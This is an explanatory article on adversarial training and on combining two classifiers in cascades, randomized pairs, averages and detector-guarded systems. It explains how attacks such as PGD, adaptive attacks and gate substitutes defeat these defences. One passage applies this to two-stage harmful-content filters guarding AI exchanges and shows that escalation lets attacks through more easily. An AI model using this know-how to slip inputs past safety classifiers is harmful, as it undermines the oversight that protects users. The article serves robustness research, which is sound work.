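# Adversarial training of classifiers in sequence, and whether stronger training attacks improve robustness on new data

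## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and classifiers in sequence

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within set limits, so that the classifier misclassifies it. For images, the limits are usually so tight that a person sees no difference between the original and the altered copy.

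Researchers have worked on defences for more than a decade, and most have failed. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that were later found to be ineffective. The main defence that has held up is adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training scales poorly to large models, gives little protection against kinds of change that were absent from training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

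The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits how much the attacker can change an input. In most work on images, the attacker may raise or lower each pixel value by at most ε. A common choice is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

A small calculation shows how tiny changes to an image can change a classifier's output. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image "truck" if the sum is positive and "cat" if it is negative. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a truck scores +0.50. The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by 0.96,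 to −0.46, so the label becomes "cat". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the score by about 0.02.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general form of this argument. With n input values and weights of average magnitude m, an attacker can shift the score by ε·m·n, which grows with the size of the image even when ε stays fixed. On a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, their attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although it was allowed a large change to each pixel, up to a quarter of the brightness range.

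### Training against an attack

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on average. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is large when the model gives little probability to the correct label y of input x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this objective:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size.

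The inner maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause with a permitted change δ, for fixed weights. The trainer then chooses weights that keep this loss small. A model that brought the whole expression close to zero would resist every attack within the budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the formula averages over all the inputs the model might receive, and a trainer has only a finite training set.

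Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so the trainer uses an approximate procedure called the training attack. One step of adversarial training then goes as follows.

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Run the training attack on the current model, which yields a change δ for each image that raises the loss and stays within the budget.
3. Compute how the loss on the altered images depends on the weights, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.
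4. Throw the altered images away and take the next batch.

The altered images are discarded because they were the worst case for the model's previous weights, so the attack has to start again each time the weights change. Danskin's theorem provides the mathematical justification for step 3. Under its conditions, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. Those conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, or for attacks that find only an approximate worst case. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

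The training attack that needs the least computation takes one step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to find which direction of change in each pixel value raises the loss. It then moves every value by the full ε in that direction. For a linear model, this is the worst case, as in the truck example. But the loss of a deep network is not linear in the input, so a direction that raises the loss at the starting point may no longer do so once the image has moved the full distance.

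Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking several smaller steps of size α and computing the gradient afresh at each one:

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x + δ), −ε, +ε ).

The clipping pulls any value that has left the budget back within it, and the attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. To check whether PGD was missing points with much higher loss, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that further gradient search would find little improvement on the attack, though it does not rule out isolated points with higher loss that no gradient leads to.

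Each step of a training attack needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient, which is about as much work as an ordinary weight update. Training with a K-step attack therefore takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019). One-step training takes only about twice as much. In the paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 780 minutes and seven-step PGD training took 5,418.

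Whether the extra steps justify the added computation is less clear than it once seemed. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, networks trained on FGSM with large perturbation budgets had no resistance to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, then got one-step training to work by starting the attack from a random point. However, networks trained this way can suddenly lose all robustness to multi-step attacks during training, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting.

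### What a robustness figure measures

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. It is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs and which attack were used. The inputs may be the training examples or held-out data, which the model never saw in training. The attack may be the one used in training or a stronger evaluation attack, run after training with more steps, more restarts or a different method.

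| | Under the training attack | Under a stronger evaluation attack |
|---|---|---|
| **On training data** | How well the model fits the examples it practised on | Whether that fit survives a better attack on the same examples |
| **On held-out data** | Whether the robustness carries over to new inputs | The closest estimate of what a capable attacker would achieve |

A model's measured robustness can depend considerably on the choice of attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. On attacked versions of the same images, it scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step PGD used to train it, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten points relative to twenty-step PGD.

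Robust accuracy depends on the data as well as the attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model reaches 90% accuracy on its training examples under the training attack, 50% on held-out data under the same attack, and 46% on held-out data under a stronger one. Of the 44 points lost, 40 come from the change of data and four from the change of attack. The 40 points are the robust generalisation gap. A stronger training attack might well recover the four points, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to recover the 40. In practice the gap can widen during training, because held-out robust accuracy may fall while training robust accuracy is still rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

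The usual evaluation attack today is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies it to every model it lists. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports that the most robust of its 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The accuracy under attack is far above the earlier 45.8%, even though the test is tougher. But the model still misclassifies about one image in four under attack, and its accuracy on clean images is about six points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary classifier.

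Even AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. The quantity of interest is the adversarial risk, the share of inputs on which *some* permitted change causes an error, and an attack can count only the errors it finds. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the classifier's answer on a given input. To produce one, a certifier computes a bound on the worst output that any permitted change could cause. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, call a certifier sound if every input it passes is robust. A sound certifier may still fail to pass robust inputs because its bound is loose. With a sound certifier, the true robust accuracy therefore lies between the share of inputs that are both classified correctly and certified, and the share still classified correctly under the best known attack.

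The gap between those limits can be wide, and certificates have mostly been available for small budgets. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) reduced the provable error on CIFAR images from 80% to 36.4% at a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

### Gradient masking

An upper limit on robustness is not very informative if it comes from a weak attack. PGD needs useful gradients to find adversarial examples. Some defences make the gradients unhelpful without removing the adversarial examples, so PGD fails to find them. This is called gradient masking, and it has misled many careful researchers.

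Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, which changes in jumps and so has no usable gradient. Its designers adapted PGD to the encoding, trained against that attack, and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% in their tests. The defence was less robust than adversarial training alone because its training attack was too weak to find the most damaging examples, so the model never trained on them.

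Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They list some warning signs of this problem: a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, an attacker without access to the model's weights does better than one who has them, random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, or a much larger budget does not help the attacker.

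The remedy is to test each defence with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence by someone who knows exactly how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen published defences they tested, even though the designers of nearly all of them had run adaptive tests of their own. No single attack would have been enough for all thirteen. The researchers also found that many defences, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone, for the same reason as thermometer encoding.

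Pairs of classifiers have the same problem. A rule that passes an input from one classifier to another is discontinuous and gives PGD no gradient to follow. An attack on either classifier alone can fail even when the pair is easy to fool.

### Classifiers in sequence

Adversarial training as described so far produces one model. When training in sequence, the trainer trains a first classifier, freezes its weights, and then trains a second classifier to cover the first one's failures. If the two fail on different inputs, an attacker may need a single change that defeats both, and such changes should be rarer than those that defeat one. The min-max objective still applies, but the trainer now has to decide whether the inner attack targets the first classifier, the second, or both together under the rule that combines them.

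A separately trained second classifier can still share the first one's weaknesses, because adversarial examples transfer: a change computed against one network often fools another. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, PGD examples computed on an independently trained robust copy of their CIFAR-10 network cut the original's accuracy from 87.3% to 64.2%, more than half the drop caused by attacking the original directly. Examples computed on an ordinarily trained copy only reduced it to 86.0%. So two networks trained the same way share a good part of their weaknesses, and a trainer who wants a useful second classifier has to make it different on purpose.

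Anyone who reads further in this literature should know that "cascade" has two meanings in it.

In one usage, a cascade is a chain of models that remain in use together. Mangal and colleagues define it this way for classifiers with certificates. The system consults the classifiers in a fixed order and returns the first answer that a classifier can certify. If none can certify its answer, the system returns the last classifier's answer. The cascades of Wong, Metzen and colleagues are also of this type.

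In the other usage, the chain consists of training runs, and only the last model is deployed. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) computed multi-step adversarial examples on a network that already had adversarial training. They then trained a new network on these examples and on one-step examples computed on the new network itself. This avoids running a multi-step attack at every update but loses much of the benefit. Athalye and colleagues put the resulting accuracy at 16% at a budget of 0.015, against over 70% for PGD training. In *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades*, Vijaykeerthy, Suri and colleagues (2018) passed the weights from each model to the next and introduced a new attack at each stage, mixing in some examples from earlier attacks so that the model would stay robust to them. Because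 an attacker faces only one classifier in either system, these results do not directly show how robust a pair of classifiers would be.

When two classifiers stay in use together, the practical questions are which attack the second should train against and whether the pair then withstands attacks aimed at both together. A more basic question, which also applies to a single classifier, is whether a stronger training attack that takes more compute improves robustness on new inputs or only the fit to the training examples.

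## Rules for combining two classifiers, and what an attacker must do under each

For a given input, S1 is the set of perturbations within the budget that make the first classifier wrong, and S2 is the set that make the second wrong. If a classifier gets the unperturbed input wrong, its set includes the zero perturbation.

One invented example illustrates all the rules below. Of 100 inputs, an attacker can fool the first classifier on 30 and the second on 20. These include 12 inputs on which the attacker can fool either one. For 8 of those 12, some perturbation lies in both S1 and S2, so it fools both classifiers at once. For the other 4, every perturbation that fools one classifier leaves the other correct. The attacker can fool only the first classifier on 18 inputs, only the second on 8, and neither on 62. The table gives the attacker's chance of success on an input of each kind.

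| Which classifiers the attacker can fool | Inputs | Either can block | First escalates, second decides | One drawn at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, with the same perturbation | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both, but never with the same one | 4 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Only the first | 18 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Only the second | 8 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Neither | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected successes** | **100** | **8** | **38** | **23** |

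### Either classifier can block

Suppose both classifiers screen inputs for harmful content, and the system refuses an input if either one flags it. To get a harmful input through, the attacker needs a single perturbation that lies in both sets (S1 ∩ S2). In the example, such a perturbation exists for 8 inputs, compared with the 20 on which the better classifier fails alone. The separate failure counts of 30 and 20 only limit this number to between 0 and 20.

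The same rule applies when a detector, a network trained to recognise adversarial examples, guards an ordinary classifier. The attacker has to make the classifier wrong without setting off the detector. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, froze a CIFAR-10 classifier, attached a detector to it, and attacked the two together with steps in the direction

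(1 − σ) · sign(gradient of the classifier's loss) + σ · sign(gradient of the detector's loss).

When σ = 0, the method is an ordinary attack on the classifier, and when σ = 1, it targets only the detector. The attack worked only with small steps, a quarter of the size used against the classifier alone.

A weighted sum of the two losses can grow large because one network is badly fooled while the other still works. The two gradients may also point in different directions, so that a step against one network undoes progress against the other. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) address this conflict in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* with two methods from Bryniarski and colleagues. The selective method checks at each step which network still gives the right answer and raises only that network's loss. The orthogonal method makes each step perpendicular to the gradient of the other network's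 loss, so that it disturbs that network as little as possible.

According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), the most difficult step in attacking a classifier and detector together is constructing a suitable loss. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence whose designers chose the wrong loss when they tested it. The defence had one detector per class, and an attacker needed to fool only the detector for the class that the classifier predicted. The designers' attack instead raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes, so it could raise the "dog" detector's score when the classifier had predicted "truck". The failure of an attack with a mismatched loss is weak evidence that S1 ∩ S2 is empty.

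### The first classifier escalates and the second decides

Suppose instead that the first classifier can only pass inputs that look harmless and send the rest to the second classifier, whose decision is final. The attacker can succeed by getting the first classifier to pass the input, or by letting it escalate and then fooling the second. Any perturbation in the union S1 ∪ S2 succeeds, and 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 inputs have one, so the pair is weaker than either classifier alone. Even a perfect second classifier would leave 30 successes, because those inputs never reach it.

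When either classifier can block an input, the first classifier's answer is final if it is "harmful", whereas under escalation it is final if it is "harmless". The comparison is therefore reversed for false alarms, because a harmless input is refused after one mistaken flag when either can block, but only after two under escalation.

This is a good reason to use escalation despite its weaker security. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at the AI company Anthropic whose first stage screens every exchange and passes about a tenth of them to a second stage that uses more compute. Because a flag from the first stage does not itself cause a refusal, the designers could make that stage flag more exchanges, which shrinks S1.

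### One classifier drawn at random

A randomized pair draws one classifier for each input, and the attacker must choose a perturbation without knowing which classifier will be drawn. A perturbation in both sets always succeeds, while one only in S1 succeeds when the system draws the first classifier. With equal odds, the expected number of successes is 8 + ½ · (4 + 18 + 8) = 23, which is worse for the defender than the 20 from always using the second classifier.

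Changing the odds does not rescue the pair. If the system draws the first classifier with probability q, the expected number of successes is

8 + 18q + 8(1 − q) + 4 · max(q, 1 − q).

This rises from 20 at q = 0 to 23 at q = ½ and 30 at q = 1. The last term contains a maximum because, on those 4 inputs, the attacker can attack whichever classifier the system draws more often.

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) nevertheless gave a theoretical argument that for any deterministic classifier there is a more robust randomized one. It proposed building a randomized pair by Boosted Adversarial Training, which trains the second classifier on attacks against the first alone. But the argument does not show that any particular pair is more robust.

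Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a given pair benefits. Write η1 and η2 for the two adversarial risks, and p for the share of inputs where the attacker can fool each classifier but never both with the same perturbation. Their theorem for two classifiers has two cases:

- If p > |η1 − η2|, drawing with equal odds is the unique best choice. The pair's risk is then ½(η1 + η2 − p), lower than that of either classifier.
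- Otherwise, no odds do better than always using the more robust classifier.

Choosing between the two classifiers with equal odds, instead of always using the better one, adds half the difference between their risks, because the system uses the worse classifier half the time. It also subtracts p/2, because on shared inputs with no common perturbation the attacker has to guess which classifier the system will draw. In the example, p is 0.04, less than the difference of 0.10, so randomizing does not help. The formula gives a risk of ½(0.30 + 0.20 − 0.04) = 0.23, as in the table. If 11 of the 12 shared inputs had no common perturbation, p would be 0.11 and the risk 0.195, slightly better than the second classifier's 0.20.

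The theorem also limits how good a pair can get. The share p cannot exceed the smaller of the two risks, since it counts only inputs on which the attacker can fool both classifiers. It follows that, whatever the odds,

risk of the pair ≥ min{ ½ · max(η1, η2), min(η1, η2) }.

In the example, this is min{0.15, 0.20} = 0.15. Reaching it requires that the attacker can fool the first classifier on all 20 inputs where they can fool the second, but never both with the same perturbation. If one classifier has more than twice the risk of the other, randomizing cannot help. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that a large p is hard to get in practice because adversarial examples transfer between networks.

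The usual attack on a randomized pair is expected-loss PGD, which follows the gradient of the average loss. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that, for binary linear classifiers, this attack can fail to find a perturbation that fools one member even when one exists. At each step, the attack behaves like ordinary PGD against a blend of the classifiers, which need not resemble any classifier in the ensemble.

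Maximising the expected loss can miss a perturbation that fools one of the classifiers. In an invented example, the input has two values and the perturbation can have length at most 1. The first classifier fails if the first value rises by more than 0.9, and the second fails if the second value does. The perturbation (1, 0) fools the first classifier and therefore succeeds half the time. Expected-loss PGD starting from zero raises both values equally and ends at about (0.71, 0.71), which fools neither classifier. More steps would not help, because the average logistic loss is higher there (0.60) than at (1, 0), where it is 0.54.

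ARC, the alternative in the 2022 paper, considers the classifiers one at a time. It estimates the shortest path to each classifier's decision boundary and keeps a change to the input only if expected accuracy does not rise. For a classifier that chooses at random among four independently trained CIFAR-10 networks, Dbouk and Shanbhag measured 54.5% accuracy under expected-loss PGD and 51.4% under an improved version of ARC.

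*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that finding the best perturbation against many classifiers is NP-hard in general, even when the classifiers are linear. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) proves a similar result when the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the data. With only two classifiers, the attacker can avoid this difficulty by searching for a perturbation against both, then one against each alone, and keeping the best, although each search is still approximate for a deep network.

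### Averaging the outputs

Many ensembles add up the classifiers' scores for each class and return the class with the highest total. A perturbation that fools neither classifier cannot fool such a pair, because both still rank the correct class first. A perturbation that fools only one may fool the pair, depending on how confident each classifier is. A perturbation that fools both always succeeds if there are only two classes, but it can fail if there are more, because the classifiers may rank different wrong classes first and leave the correct class with the highest total. In the example, the attacker succeeds on between 8 and 38 inputs if there are two classes, and on at most 38 if there are more.

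Averaging two classifiers can also do worse than using either one alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag give an example with two linear classifiers that score an input (a, b) as a + b and a − b. A positive score is correct. On the inputs (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), the first classifier scores +1 and −3, and the second scores −3 and +1. Each is right on one input, and stays right under any perturbation shorter than about 0.7. The two scores sum to −2 on both inputs, so their average is negative and wrong on both, even without an attack. If the two inputs are equally common, each classifier has a risk of 1/2 and the average has a risk of 1. Choosing between the two classifiers at random can never have a higher risk than the worse classifier has alone.

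Real networks usually do better than this. In tests by Dbouk and Shanbhag, an average of two CIFAR-10 networks trained to work together had 50.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 48.7% for one network. An average is easier to test than the other combinations because it has a usable gradient and PGD can be run on it as on a single network.

### Hard gates and their substitutes

Cascades choose between classifiers with a gate, a yes-or-no test on the input. Suppose the cascade uses the first classifier's answer when that classifier's confidence is at least 0.90, and the second classifier's answer otherwise. An attacker with a perturbation that fools the second classifier must also push the first one's confidence below 0.90. Lowering it from 0.97 to 0.96 doesn't change the gate's decision, so the gate's gradient is zero there. At 0.90 the decision changes abruptly, and the gradient does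 not exist. PGD therefore follows only the gradient of whichever classifier is currently in use, and it may never find the switch to the second classifier that would make the attack succeed. This is gradient masking, even if each classifier has useful gradients of its own.

The attacker can get around this by replacing the test with a quantity that changes smoothly and tends to change with the test's result. Here the attacker can use the confidence itself, lowering it step by step until the gate switches.

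Mangal and colleagues did this for cascades that hand over when a classifier cannot certify its answer. Say the attacker wants classifier i to answer, because it already gives the wrong label. Every earlier classifier must then fail to certify its answer, while classifier i must succeed. The substitute objective has a term for each requirement:

- For each earlier classifier, push its scores towards equality across all classes. This brings the input close to a decision boundary, where certification tends to fail.
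- For classifier i, raise the score of the wrong label, which moves the input away from the boundary.

If classifier i is the last in the cascade, its answer counts without a certificate, so the attacker only has to make it wrong.

The substitutes weaken the attack only slightly. On a cascade of seven classifiers for handwritten digits, an attack through the real certification procedure took 4.34 minutes per batch of 32 images and cut accuracy to 4.9%. An attack through the substitute took 0.06 minutes per batch and cut accuracy to 7.7%. On a cascade of five CIFAR-10 classifiers, the two attacks left accuracy within one percentage point of each other.

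A gate can also be a trained model. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, study systems in which a router sends each input to one of several models or human experts. The cost of a routing decision is the sum over experts j of c_j · 1[router picks j], where c_j is the cost of giving the input to j. The bracket is either 0 or 1, so it has the same flat steps as any other gate. They replace the sum with

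Σ_j τ_j · Φ(x, j),

where Φ is a smooth loss, such as cross-entropy, that is small when the router gives j a high score. The weight τ_j is the total cost of all the experts other than j, so it is large when j is the one to prefer. An attacker who raises this sum drives inputs away from the best expert.

An attacker can also lower the term for one chosen expert so that more inputs are sent to that expert. Montreuil and colleagues give the example of a specialist who is paid per query and shares the fees with the attacker. This attack can succeed even if every answer is correct, so S1 and S2 do not cover every way a gate can fail.

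A gated pair returns one of its two classifiers' answers, so a perturbation that makes both classifiers wrong always makes the pair wrong, and one that makes neither wrong never does. In the example, the attacker succeeds on 8 to 38 inputs, depending on how well they can control which classifier the gate selects. A substitute loss only guides the search, so the tester still has to test each resulting perturbation against the real system with its gates in place.

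### Which attack to train the second classifier against

The first classifier is frozen before the second one trains, so training can change S2 but not S1. The combination rule determines which perturbations are worth removing from S2.

If either classifier can block an input, the first still blocks a perturbation that fools only the second. The training attack should therefore search for perturbations that fool both, and perfect training would reduce the 8 successes to 0. Under escalation, the second classifier receives only the inputs that the first flags, so the useful training examples are those the first correctly flags. The training attack should then fool the second classifier while the first still flags the input. At best, this reduces 38 successes to 30.

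When one of the two classifiers is chosen at random, the formula ½(η1 + η2 − p) implies that the trainer can improve the pair by lowering the second classifier's risk and by reducing the number of perturbations that fool both. Training on attacks against the first classifier alone does not protect the second, so the training attack has to target the pair's expected error. It should target the combined output when the classifiers are averaged, and it also has to influence the gate when the pair is gated.

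Choosing the wrong attack can greatly reduce the attacker's success rate. Suppose that after training the attacker can fool the second classifier on all 100 inputs, but never with a perturbation that also fools the first. The attacker would succeed on no inputs if either classifier can block, on 50 on average if one classifier is chosen at random with equal probability, and on all 100 under escalation.

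## Training the second classifier on attacks against the first alone

The cheapest way to train a second classifier is to attack the frozen first classifier once, store the adversarial examples, and train the second on them as though they were ordinary images. If δ₁(x) is the stored perturbation for input x, the trainer solves

minimise over θ₂: the average over (x, y) of L(θ₂, x + δ₁(x), y).

This objective keeps the perturbations fixed while the weights θ₂ change during training, so the second classifier never trains on an attack against itself. The min-max objective instead takes a maximum over δ inside the average.

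With a 20-step attack and 200 training epochs, adversarial training needs about 200 × 21 = 4,200 forward-and-backward passes per image. Training on stored adversarial examples needs only about 20 + 200 = 220, because the attack runs once.

### Stored examples for a single deployed model

Several methods train one deployed model on adversarial examples computed on other networks. In ensemble adversarial training, which Florian Tramèr and others proposed in 2017, the other networks have had only ordinary training. According to Na and colleagues, the trainer computes one-step adversarial examples on these networks and on the model being trained.

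Their own cascade method instead takes its attack examples from a network that has already had adversarial training. They chose this after testing how well multi-step attacks transfer between small CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Examples computed on an ordinary network reduced the accuracy of another ordinary network to 2.7%, but that of an adversarially trained network only to 55.8%. Examples computed on an adversarially trained network reduced the accuracy of another such network to 28.5%. Attacks transferred best between networks trained in the same way, so an adversarially trained network was the better source of examples for training another.

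At first the results looked good. Under a multi-step attack at 4/255, a 110-layer network trained only on one-step examples had 9.2% accuracy. Ensemble adversarial training raised this to 21.1% and the cascade method to 33.4%. The cascade reached 42.5% with an added penalty that keeps the network's internal representation of an altered image close to that of the original.

Most of the gain disappeared under a stronger attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the network. At the same budget, the baseline network classified 4 of 100 test images correctly, and the cascade network classified 5, or 15 with the added penalty. Athalye and colleagues quote the last figure as 16%, far below the 70% or more for PGD training. They tried to lower it and could not.

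The same network did much better against attacks computed on other networks, so training on another network's adversarial examples had mainly protected it against attacks of that kind. Na and colleagues tested the version with the penalty on adversarial examples from seven separately trained networks, at the much larger budget of 16/255, and its accuracy never fell below 63.9%.

Adversarial Model Cascades, from Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, fits this pattern only loosely. At each stage, 80% of the altered images come from the newest attack and the other 20% from earlier ones. One version computes these images on the model itself, and the other uses a proxy, a separate network trained to imitate the model's answers. Robustness rose modestly, by an average of 6.2% on handwritten digits, 5.1% on photographs of house numbers and 2.7% on CIFAR-10.

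A classifier that resists only transferred attacks is of little use on its own, because an attacker can attack it directly. It might be more useful in a pair where the system picks one of the two classifiers at random, since an attack aimed at the first may not fool the second.

### Why a random mixture might beat any single classifier

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats robustness as a game between a defender, who chooses a classifier, and an attacker, who chooses a perturbation for every input. The attacker gains 1 for each misclassified input and loses λ, a penalty between 0 and 1, for each input they change. The penalty represents limited computing power or the risk of detection.

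If two classes, truck and cat, overlap near the decision boundary, the attacker pushes every truck within ε of the boundary over to the cat side. The band these trucks left now contains only cats, which the classifier labels "truck". The defender's best reply is to relabel the band as "cat", but this brings the trucks just beyond the band within the attacker's reach, so the attacker's best choice also changes. Pinot and colleagues prove that no single classifier and single attack are each the best reply to the other. Examples stored from an attack on one classifier are therefore not the worst case for a classifier trained to resist them.

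Their second theorem covers a defender who chooses at random, using the first classifier with probability q and otherwise a second one that relabels the band. If q is larger than both λ and 1 − λ, the attacker's best total score is strictly lower than against the first classifier alone. The table gives the attacker's best score per input in the groups that matter for the proof.

| Inputs | Against the first classifier alone | Against the mixture |
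|---|---|---|
| Trucks in the band | 1 − λ | 1 − λ |
| Cats in the band | 1 | q |
| Trucks just beyond the band | 0 | 0 |
| Cats that the attacker can move into the band | 1 − λ | q − λ |

The defender's loss falls by 1 − q on every cat in the table and does not rise on the trucks. Only the penalty protects the trucks just beyond the band. The attacker could fool the second classifier by moving one of them into the band, but the penalty for doing so, λ, is larger than the gain, 1 − q.

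The second classifier's weight, 1 − q, must be smaller than λ, and the guaranteed improvement is proportional to that weight, so it approaches zero as the penalty does. In the usual robustness test, the attacker incurs no penalty for changing an input, so the theorem guarantees no improvement. Whether a mixture helps in that test depends on how many new attacks the second classifier makes possible.

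An example by Pinot and colleagues shows the trade-off. The attacker can fool the first classifier on 8 inputs, and adversarial training would reduce this to 7. Choosing randomly between the two classifiers with equal odds leaves 2 of the original attacks certain to work, makes the other 6 work half the time, and adds 3 new attacks that also work half the time. The expected number of successes is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5. With 7 new attacks instead of 3, it would be 8.5, which is worse than having no defence.

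The theorem also assumes that there are only two classes, that any input could belong to either, and that the second classifier is an exact best reply to the attack. A trainer with a finite set of images can only approximate such a reply. The theorem covers only attackers who do not randomise, but this matters little, because a random attack against a fixed mixture scores the average of the attacks it chooses from and so can't beat the best of them.

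### Boosted Adversarial Training

Boosted Adversarial Training is the practical version of this idea. It trains the first network adversarially, attacks that network on every training image, saves the attacked images, and trains a second network on them in the ordinary way. It then tries a range of weights for combining the two networks and keeps the best.

Pinot and colleagues used large 28-layer networks and a 20-step PGD attack, with a limit of 8/255 on the size of changes to an input. They gave the first classifier a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. With these weights, the theorem applies only if λ is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the attacker's penalty for changing an input would have to be more than a fifth of the reward for a misclassification. Their PGD attack had the size limit but no such penalty.

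The pair classified 55% of attacked CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 42% for a single network with adversarial training. Accuracy on clean images was 80% for the pair and 83% for the single network. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, accuracy under attack rose from 26% to 40%.

Part of the 13-point gain on CIFAR-10 came from the choice of first classifier. The pair that scored 55% used a first classifier that scored 46% by itself. When Pinot and colleagues built a pair on the 42% classifier instead, the pair scored 52%. So the second classifier seemed to add nine or ten points.

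The evaluation was careful by the standards of the time. The attack took 100 steps, five times as many as in training, and kept the best result from three random starts. Doubling the number of steps changed nothing, the loss had settled by the end, and a large enough perturbation budget brought accuracy down to zero. The pair therefore passed sensible checks for gradient masking. But these checks test how well an attack maximises its objective, so they could not detect that the attack was maximising the wrong objective.

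### What expected-loss PGD attacks

Dbouk and Shanbhag traced the problem to the gradient of the expected loss. Suppose both classifiers are linear, with weight vectors w₁ and w₂, and the correct label y is +1 or −1. The gradient is then

−y · (q₁c₁w₁ + q₂c₂w₂),

where qᵢ is the probability of drawing classifier i, and cᵢ is the probability that classifier i currently gives to the wrong label. PGD would take exactly the same step against a single linear classifier with weights q₁c₁w₁ + q₂c₂w₂. This averaged classifier changes from step to step, and the system never uses it.

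The two terms can even cancel. In a small version of Dbouk and Shanbhag's counterexample, the classifiers score an input x as 1 + x and 1 − x, a positive score is correct, and the attack can change x by at most 2. Moving x from 0 to 2 fools the second classifier, but the two gradients at 0 are equal and opposite, so an attack that starts there never moves.

A random start would escape from that trap, but on real networks random starts did not strengthen the attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag used Boosted Adversarial Training to build a pair of ResNet-20s, which are small 20-layer networks. The pair's accuracy under expected-loss PGD was 61.10% without a random start, 62.80% with one random start, and 62.95% with the best of ten. The attack did slightly worse with ten starts than with one, even though choosing the best of ten can only raise the expected loss.

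This can happen when one classifier is robust and the other is fragile. As a hypothetical example, suppose the system picks the robust one with probability 0.9. One perturbation fools only the robust classifier, whose loss is 1.0, while the fragile one's is 0.1. Another fools only the fragile classifier, which becomes very confident in the wrong label. Its loss is 12, while the robust one's is 0.5.

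| Perturbation | Expected loss | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the robust classifier | 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 | 0.9 |
| Fools the fragile classifier | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 12 = 1.65 | 0.1 |

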